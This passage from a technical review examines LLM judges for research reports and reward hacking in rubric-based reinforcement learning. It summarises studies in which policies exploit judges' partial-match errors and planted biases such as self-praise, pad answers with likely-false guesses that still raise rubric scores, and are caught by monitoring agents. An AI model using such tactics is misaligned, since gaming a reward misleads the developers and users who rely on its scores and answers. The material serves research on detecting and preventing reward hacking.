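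Each of 45 reports received two ratings from experts in its subject. Five judge models then scored the reports with increasing amounts of help. The table gives the judges' average agreement with the experts.

| What the judge receives | Spearman's ρ | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.59 | 68% |
| General dimensions of quality | 0.62 | 77% |
| The 101 items as well | 0.59 | 76% |
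| The experts' guidance as well | 0.71 | 84% |
| Two experts compared with each other | 0.74 | 79% |

The 101 items slightly lowered both measures. The drop is much smaller than the differences between the five judges, so it is only weak evidence that finer criteria do harm, but they clearly didn't help. The guidance raised the correlation by 0.12. It also raised agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), from 0.33 to 0.55. Guidance on what a particular report should contain was evidently more useful than a longer list of general criteria.

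But a rubric doesn't always bring a judge closer to experts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without task-specific criteria on several kinds of long text. When judges were given the criteria, they produced an overall score or ranking. The table shows how often judges put pairs of texts in the same order as the experts, averaged over seven judges (Qwen3-32B counts twice, with and without reasoning).

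| What the experts assessed | Without a rubric | With a rubric | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 research reports from DeepResearchBench | 53% | 71% | 7 of 7 |
| 640 new research reports | 41% | 47% | 5 of 7 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 53% | 60% | 6 of 7 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 56% | 48% | 0 of 7 |

On DeepResearchBench, the rubric nearly removed the differences between judges, which is encouraging for developers who train with cheap ones. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with experts rose from 38% to 69%, and the best judge reached 72%. On the new reports, however, GPT-4o-mini didn't improve, and the best judge reached only 57%. Some figures are low because a tied score counts as wrong whenever the experts prefer one of the two reports.

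The results for surveys are more worrying. The criteria helped most judges assess structure, but made all seven worse at assessing content. Perhaps the criteria distracted the judges from things the experts valued and the judges would otherwise have noticed. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because GPT-5.2 fell from 33% to 20%, which is far below chance and suggests some problem other than poor criteria.

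### Scoring separately and comparing side by side

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several scoring methods on 80 pairs of reports, two pairs for each of 40 questions. A reviewer from the project team chose the better report in each pair, or declared a tie, without knowing which systems had written the reports. The paper's own method combines criteria for judging one report at a time with guidelines for comparing two.

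| Method | Agreement with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Combined method | 86% |
| Direct judgement of the full reports | 84% |
| Combined method, comparisons only | 83% |
| Criteria that a model writes for each pair | 79% |
| Combined method, separate scores only | 78% |
| Original scoring rules of the benchmarks that supplied the questions | 64% |

The combined method beat direct judgement by only two pairs out of 80, so its 1,099 human-reviewed criteria and guidelines made little measurable difference to the overall choice. The original rules include ResearchRubrics' weighted sum, which closely resembles a training reward. Some of these rules used an older judge, so their low score can't be attributed to rubrics alone. With the same judge, separate scores did almost as well as comparisons, although the two cover different qualities. The answers counted as correct were also based on one person's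 preferences.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues is closer to the task of choosing between similar rollouts. An AI system wrote three revisions of each of 40 reports, one meant to improve the report, one to make it worse and one to leave its quality unchanged. People then confirmed that each revision had the intended effect. The researchers tested whether each method's scores reflected the changes.

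| Method | Improvements recognised | Deteriorations recognised | Equal quality recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 80% | 48% | 67% | 65% |
| Same criteria, each report scored separately | 15% | 35% | 74% | 41% |
| Original scoring rules | 53% | 40% | 15% | 36% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The first two methods used the same judge and covered the same criteria, but scoring each report separately missed 34 of the 40 improvements. The judge seems to detect clearer writing or better arguments only when it is given both versions.

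The experiment puts separate scoring at a disadvantage in one respect, because the revisions kept the facts and topics and changed the analysis, the caution of the claims and the presentation. Real rollouts also differ in which facts they contain, and those differences are easier to detect with a rubric. But as a policy learns to cover most of the rubric, the remaining differences become more like the ones in this experiment. The percentages are also somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers used the same revisions to choose the size of change that counted as "equal quality".

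Side-by-side comparison is expensive as a training reward. A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, and judges need to see each pair in both orders because they can favour whichever report comes first. Wu and colleagues recorded 688 million tokens for scoring 360 reports and checking their sources, or about 1.9 million per report. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, scoring the 1,024,000 reports in Shao and colleagues' run this way would cost about $2 million, compared with the earlier estimate of $182,000 for checking each criterion in a separate call.

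### Reports of similar length and quality

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from reports that are hard to tell apart. It has 331 comparisons: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in a set answer the same question and differ in length by at most 10%, so preferring longer reports gives little advantage. Their scores on the original benchmarks also differ by at most 10 or 30 points out of 100, depending on the benchmark.

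The researchers tested general language models and reward models trained on human preferences. The general language models compared the reports in a set without seeing the rubric. A set counts as correct only if all its reports are ranked in the right order.

| Model | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 47% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81% | 67% | 61% |
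| Skywork 8B reward model | 68% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama 70B reward model | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Guessing | 50% | 17% | 4% |

On pairs, the seven general models scored between 75% and 92%, and no trained reward model exceeded 68%. This supports using a general model as the judge. On sets of four, the Llama reward model beat five of the seven general models, but 33 sets are too few to support a firm conclusion.

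Much of the drop in accuracy from pairs to sets of four comes from the stricter test. Four reports form six pairs. A judge with an 82% chance of getting each pair right, independently of the others, would get all six right 30% of the time, which is about what Gemini achieved. GRPO doesn't need a perfect order, since a mostly correct one still gives the better reports higher advantages on average.

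When the same general models scored each report separately, still without a rubric, accuracy on pairs fell by about 25 points on average. Many scores were exactly 80 or 85, so reports of different quality often tied. A rubric should reduce ties, because a total over many criteria can take more values than the few round numbers that judges tend to give.

Liu and colleagues also examined 52 wrong judgements and attributed 63.5% of them to judges weighing criteria that weren't in the rubric. Some of the others came from gaps in knowledge. One judge called a Chinese film's box-office figure of 154.46 *yi* yuan a fabrication because it read *yi*, which means 100 million, as a billion. Another judge preferred a report with no references, partly for its precise-looking numbers, while remarking that its citations might not be real.

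It is less clear whether the largest category consists of real errors, because the correct answers come partly from rubrics, and a judge that disagrees with a flawed rubric can count as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini first scored the reports under the original benchmarks' rules. Three annotators who had a PhD or were studying for one then ranked the reports using the same rubrics. The researchers discarded cases where the annotators' rankings completely disagreed with the scores or the annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

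In one published case, a specialist could reasonably prefer the report that the rubric scores lower. The question concerns reinforcement learning for small language models and distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The rubric gives one report 10 of 18 points and the other 6. Six of the 18 points are for three similar explanations of why distillation works better, and the higher-scoring report gives all three. But it repeatedly cites one older model and a blog. The lower-scoring report cites 32 different sources, including recent work, and presents experimental evidence that reinforcement learning does help small models. All three judges preferred the lower-scoring report, and Liu and colleagues count that choice as an error.

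### How far experts agree with each other

No score can match every expert if the experts disagree. Hwang and colleagues collected agreement figures from several benchmarks in which experts compared whole reports.

| Benchmark | Two experts | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchBench | 68% | 71% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55% | 52% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different questions and procedures. For example, Hwang and colleagues' annotators could declare ties on ScholarQA-CS2, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Within a row, the judge usually agrees with experts less often than experts agree with each other.

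A score can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose experts share a common view of which report is better, and each expert's choice matches it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 68% of the time, p is 0.80, so a score that always followed the common view would agree with a single expert 80% of the time. This could explain how the judge on DeepResearchBench, and Han and colleagues' judges with expert guidance, exceeded the agreement between experts.

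Experts sometimes want different things from a report. One may want a short answer and another every relevant study, and a single score can match at most one of these preferences. The calculation doesn't account for this because it treats disagreement as random error around a shared view. Hwang and colleagues also found that the depth of annotators' expertise affected their assessments, so a developer has to decide whose judgement the rubric should reproduce.

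Disagreement among experts doesn't explain all of a score's errors. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at cases where the experts agreed, Kendall's τ for single reports rose from 0.25 to just 0.36, so the benchmark's score still often differed from the experts' shared view.

### Asking experts about the trained agent

None of these tests uses reports from a policy trained to maximise the score being tested, so a score that agrees well with experts before training may agree less well afterwards. Experts could test this more directly by comparing reports the same model wrote before and after training, without knowing which is which. Comparing the trained agent with one trained for the same time on a different reward would also show whether the rubric itself caused any difference.

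The human comparison in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which slightly favoured its agent over DR Tulu, partly tests whether rubric scores agree with experts about whole reports. But both agents had trained with rubrics, and 30 questions are too few to detect a moderate preference. If experts preferred one agent's report 60% of the time and never declared a tie, 30 comparisons would miss the difference about four times in five at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting it four times in five would take about 194 comparisons.

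Hwang and colleagues' annotators took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, or roughly 32 minutes for every two. At that speed, the 194 comparisons would take about 100 hours. They would cost $3,200 at the $31 an hour those annotators earned, or $11,400 at Mercor's average of $111 an hour. Even the higher figure is about a fifth of the estimated $54,000 for the GPUs in Shao and colleagues' run.

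## When the agent learns to exploit the judge's mistakes

Experiments show that policies learn to exploit a judge's predictable mistakes. The best evidence comes from models that answer medical and science questions without searching. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, found audits of the checkers used for agents but no study of how those checkers' errors affect training.

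### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' answers on the same criteria. Training did not use the panel's verdicts.

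Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority verdicts on answers to 1,000 questions per subject.

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

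The last two columns, which the paper calls false-positive and false-negative rates, are shares of all verdicts, since each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding. The error rates among unmet and met criteria, taken separately, are higher. The untrained policy's medical answers earned a reward of 0.25 from the panel, which suggests that they met about a quarter of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 14% of the unmet medical criteria and rejected about 27% of the met ones. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed about 75% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement is less impressive than it looks.

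Training with the weak judge improved the medical policy at first but later made it worse, even though its training reward rose until the end. The panel's reward for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain by these figures, although the paper gives a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% on HealthBench and ended at 31.6%.

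### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measure how much of the rising reward comes from judging errors by looking only at newly credited criteria. Every 25 steps, the policy answers the same 300 test questions and the training judge grades the answers. A new credit is a criterion that the judge marks as met now but didn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

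Suppose the training judge at one check credits an answer about corporate social responsibility only for identifying the main audience (weight 5). At the next check, it also credits the comparison of two standards (weight 3) and the explanation of scope (weight 2). If the whole panel rejects the comparison but at least one member accepts the explanation, the exploitation rate is 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%. The audience criterion doesn't count because the judge had already credited it.

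| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of these wrong credits would occur even if the policy did not exploit the judge. If a quarter of the medical criteria were met before training, GPT-4o-mini would have given about 18 correct credits and 10 wrong ones per 100 criteria. That makes 36% of its credits wrong, close to the starting rate of 39%. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-OSS-120B, so its steady rate in medicine is about what its ordinary errors would produce. The calculation fits less well in science, where it gives 44% for GPT-4o-mini instead of 63%. The clearest evidence of exploitation is that the rate rose under GPT-4o-mini while the panel's reward levelled off.

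Larger policies behaved the same way. With the weak medical judge, the rates for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These models earned higher rewards from the panel than the small model did, but they were no better at avoiding false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

### Which criteria the judge wrongly credits

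Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and described the judge's mistake in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The paper's examples are abstract, so the last column of the table illustrates each kind with the question about corporate social responsibility.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
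|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires both investors and regulators, but the report names only investors |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason why narrow reports suit investors, but the report only says that they do |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires an explanation of how the approaches differ in scope, but the report only says that scope matters |

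The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training.

The grading prompt already tells the judge to reject an answer that meets only part of a criterion, so adding that instruction wouldn't solve the problem. Checking criteria one at a time may not help much either, since it changed judges' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points in a test on medical answers. Splitting compound criteria could prevent many of the mistakes where a judge accepts a partial match, but it wouldn't stop a judge from inferring things the answer doesn't say.

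The shares are approximate. GPT-5.4 was prompted to explain why the training judge "was fooled", so it probably reported a mistake even when the training judge was right and the panel was wrong.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers don't know a judge's faults in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used faults planted on purpose. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, again without search.

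The researchers planted four biases, one at a time, in training on instruction following and on medical conversations. The table shows the step at which hacking began.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| A fixed three-part format | 301 | Never |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

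They defined hacking as starting when both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice of thresholds matters most for the three-part format, where the starting point ranged from step 301 to 443.

The policy tended to find a bias sooner if the favored feature already accompanied good answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The ratio was 1.02 for blessings in medical conversations, which the policy exploited from step 68, and 0.53 to 0.57 for self-praise, which it took more than 450 steps to exploit. Ordinary training makes a feature that accompanies good answers more common, which gives the policy more chances to discover that the judge rewards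 it. The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs.

Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited the other two biases because the features were too rare in those tasks. GRPO can't reinforce a feature that appears in none of the rollouts. Longer training might still have uncovered them.

Most of the features spread quickly once the policy discovered them. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to use this format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

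The self-praise bonus took the longest to find and did the most damage. Training with it lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. The policies that learned to use particular words or blessings still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

### Finding the hacking in the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training log for hacking. It sees the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a theory about what has changed, tests it with its own calculations, and narrows down when the change began.

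The monitoring agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred. The best version's estimate of when hacking began was off from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps, mostly because it was 82 steps late on the three-part format. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six cases, but with larger timing errors. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six, and showing it the scores didn't help. Blessings are easier to recognize as a sign of hacking when their number grows across steps, since a single one may look like ordinary politeness.

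This comparison includes only runs where hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A real fault may also be harder to notice than a bonus of 0.5 for one feature.

With this setup, the researchers can measure how often the planted feature appears without relying on a reference judge to assess quality correctly, because the average bonus is 0.5 times the share of answers that contain the feature. But they can't detect faults that both judges already had. In the instruction-following runs, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a model, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the test's judge may reward some of the same habits.

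### Using a stronger judge

The best-supported remedy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. This cut wrongly awarded credit to about a seventh of its previous level and improved HealthBench scores, but GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run.

The comparison depends on the panel being right, so the researchers used macro F1 to measure how well the judges agreed with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject.

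| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

By this measure, the strong training judge was as good as the panel members. When they disagree, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15 to 28% of new credits it rejected may have been correct. The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because experts also agreed with it less. However, the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody has checked the panel against people on answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

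Exploitation can go undetected if the reference judges share a fault with the training judge. A credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it, so one member with the same weakness is enough to keep a wrong credit out of the exploitation rate. OpenAI made both training judges and one of the panel members.

Using several judges reduces this risk less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated. If every pair of judges had the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to about 1.6 votes. The earlier comparison on research reports was more encouraging because three similar models made mostly different errors.

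Gupta and Joshi also describe a case in which the reference judge failed. Y. Liu and colleagues found that policies hacked judges of every size if the judges didn't reason before answering. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the reference judge, and one policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing test. A stronger judge can make hacking harder to detect because the training and reference scores rise together.

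A developer might try to save money by using the better judge on only some steps. In an arithmetic experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues used a faulty checker that accepted wrong answers containing a trigger, such as the word "python". When "python" was the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Preventing such a collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. A judge with subtler faults might need less correction, but this hasn't been tested with rubrics.

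### Stopping before the policy gets worse

If the reference score peaks in the middle of training, a developer can keep the policy from that point. Finding the peak with a panel means paying for three leading models to grade every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy itself, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions.
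2. A program calculates the average log-probability that the policy gives to each token of these answers, first with the rubric in view and then without it.
3. The gap is the second average minus the first. It is normally negative, and the best time to stop is when it is closest to zero.

For example, if the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.50 without it, the gap is ln(0.50 ÷ 0.60) = −0.18. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09. The policy has become more likely to write what it would write with the rubric even when it can't see it.

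The gap followed the panel's reward closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, the training reward was highest at or near the end, so it didn't show when to stop. On medical questions with the weak judge, policies of all three sizes would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward, out of 100, by stopping when the gap peaked, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points by stopping at the highest training reward. The method works well, but it could prevent only a small loss in these runs.

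According to the panel, the answers written with the rubric did not get worse during training. If they had, the gap would be misleading. Their medical score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, and the untrained policy already scored 0.75 with the rubric. That is about twice the policy's best score without it, so much of what the policy lacked was knowing which points to include.

The calculation doesn't use an outside judge, so it can't directly inherit a judge's faults. But the researchers validated the gap against the panel, and both could miss the same problem. The gap also depends on the rubric, so it can't detect damage to qualities that the rubric leaves out. For a research agent, the rubric may contain facts that the agent is supposed to find by searching. Seeing those facts would change the answers for reasons unrelated to what the policy has learned, and the method hasn't been tested in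 that setting.

### Dropping random criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make faults harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. At each training step, a program removes a random share of a question's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

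The program must drop the same criteria for every rollout of a question, or GRPO would compare scores that measure different things. In the earlier example about corporate social responsibility, the three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2. Report A meets those worth 5 and 2, while report D meets only the one worth 5. If the program scored D only on the criterion worth 5 and A only on the other two, D would get 1 and A would get 0.4, even though A meets every criterion that D meets.

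Dropout makes an advantage that rests on a single criterion less reliable. Suppose one answer leads another by 4 points and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. The lead then averages 2 points, whether it comes from one criterion or several. But a lead from one criterion worth 4 points disappears half the time, while a lead from four criteria worth 1 point each disappears only once in 16 times. Training should therefore favour broad improvements over single tricks, although Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

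The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. It costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also measured the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes old credits as well as new ones and depends on a single reference judge.

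The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
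| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 7 points and hardly changed the reward on the training questions, but it only slowed the decline. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, well above the late score of any dropout run. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

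The gains are also uncertain because Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, three points above ordinary training, and the other scored 23.1, about equal to it. The difference between the two runs was as large as most of the reported gains.

Dropping too many criteria can lower performance. With about 60% of them removed, the medical score was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Dropout might work less well with rubrics from *DEEPRUBRIC*, which have about seven criteria, while the medical rubrics averaged about 30. Dropping half of seven would leave only three or four.

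Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a trick can still earn points from one copy when the other is missing. If the program independently drops each of two copies half the time, both are missing only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a whole. This raised the late reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain comes from the repeated 4-billion-parameter setting. In the earlier pair of runs in that setting, grouping lowered the score by 1.1 points.

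They also tested the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ most. It scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, 1.2 points below ordinary training, and had the highest overclaim fraction among the 8-billion-parameter medical runs. DR Tulu's pruning similarly keeps the added criteria whose scores vary most. The POW3R result is a reason to test whether this pruning encourages hacking, though one run of a modified version of POW3R isn't enough to show that such rules do.

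The reference judge could distort these results in either direction. The overclaim fraction doesn't capture faults that Claude shares with GPT-4o-mini. A constant bias in Claude couldn't explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, but a bias against the policy's style that grew during training could. Late in ordinary training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Answers from the dropout runs were more varied. If Claude penalizes templates more than experts would, its scores would exaggerate the benefit of dropout, and Yang and colleagues didn't ask experts to compare the answers.

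## When the report meets the rubric and gets worse

A stronger judge prevents much of the false credit that policies learn to exploit, but it can only apply the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, a policy can earn a higher reward while its answers get worse, even if every verdict is correct. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in the policies from their experiment with weak and strong judges.

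### The same judges with and without the rubric

They compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. Their panel of three leading models judged the answers with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

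On 432 of the questions, the panel had a favourite both with and without the rubric, but it chose the same answer both times on only 120 of them. On 304, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it, and on the other 8 it lost with the rubric and won without it.

When the judges had no rubric, they also marked each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
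| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge. Better verdicts therefore prevented more than half of the decline. The rubric may not have caused all of the remaining decline, because the strong judge still gave some wrong credit.

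### What the rubric rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the kind of criteria used. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, while an absence-based one requires claims to be correct or a fault to be absent. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions by kind. The first five kinds in the table are presence-based and carry 90.2% of the weight, while the last two are absence-based and carry 8.6%.

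| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correct claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

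The policy improved most on disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer. But its safety score fell slightly, so the extra warnings evidently didn't lead the judges to rate the answers as safer.

Presence-based criteria can still check facts. One of them requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and an answer that claims the opposite fails it. But such a criterion checks only the fact it names, so the many other claims in a long answer can be false with little or no effect on the score.

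Suppose a rubric for the question about corporate social responsibility similarly assigns 10 of its 11 points for presence. The policy hasn't found how two published standards differ, so it adds five guesses to its report. One is right, two are false and two are too vague to check.

| Criterion | Points | Before the guesses | After the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the main audience of narrow reporting | 5 | Met | Met |
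| Explains how the approaches differ in scope | 2 | Met | Met |
| Gives a real difference between the standards | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no false statements | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Every verdict is correct, and the reward rises because the one lucky guess earns more than the false ones cost. If a guess is right with probability p, earns w points when it is right and loses c points when it is wrong, adding it raises the expected reward whenever

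p > c ÷ (w + c)

In the example, this threshold is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%, so the policy can gain reward by adding claims that are probably false. Once the report contains one false statement, it has already failed the last criterion, and further wrong guesses lose no more points. To discourage guesses that are less than 90% likely to be right, the penalty would need to be 27 points, almost three times the rest of the rubric.

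### Why faults are harder to list than contents

A rubric author who knows the subject can usually list what a question's answer should contain before seeing any answers, but there is no obvious limit to the ways an answer could go wrong.

In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers that the capital of France is Paris but places the city in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. A new criterion about the continent would catch this error, but not a wrong population or founding date. Gunjal and colleagues tried to predict such mistakes with pitfall criteria, which had no measurable benefit.

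A general criterion, such as "contains no false statements", covers errors that nobody predicted. But to confirm that a report meets it, the judge has to check every claim, which can mean repeating much of the research. A specific criterion, such as "names investors", can be confirmed from a single passage.

### How strong the evidence is

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is correlational. They tracked answers to the same questions at eight points in training. When an answer met more presence-based criteria, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of its claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with meeting more of these criteria (−0.01). The policy may therefore have made more claims with about the same accuracy.

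A direct test would be to change the balance of the rubric and train again, which the researchers leave to future work. The size of the decline is also uncertain because each setup was run only once.

The same policy's marks fell less on HealthBench questions, which it hadn't trained on. Judges without a rubric lowered its overall mark only from 4.64 to 4.41, probably because its answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That balance can't explain the smaller drop in these marks, because neither the policy nor the judges had those rubrics. Over the same training, the policy's score on HealthBench's own rubrics rose by about ten points. A benchmark scored by rubric can therefore fail to show a decline that judges without the rubric notice,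 even if physicians wrote its criteria.

Judges without a rubric may not be the better standard. In this experiment, they still had detailed instructions, which included counting false claims. An answer with one or two minor errors gets 5 for factual correctness, and one with three or four gets 3. If one claim in twenty is false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error, and an answer 2.8 times as long contains about three. The longer answer would get a lower mark even though the same share of its claims was true. Under the instructions, a long list with several errors should also score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. A patient might well prefer the shorter answer too, but the rule favours the untrained model because its answers are short.

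Judges without a rubric can also overlook a decline. When Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a policy with a bonus for self-praise, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, hardly changed. Chen and colleagues found that their judges agreed with experts on research reports from DeepResearchBench less often without a rubric than with one.

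The loss of conciseness is the most reliable finding, because answer length can be measured without a judge. Whether the trained policy is worse overall depends on how much a reader values completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts only on individual criteria, so the natural next test would be to have physicians compare whole answers blind.

### Copied text and surplus citations

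These policies answered from memory. An agent that searches has more material for padding, because every page it opens contains relevant-looking text it can copy.

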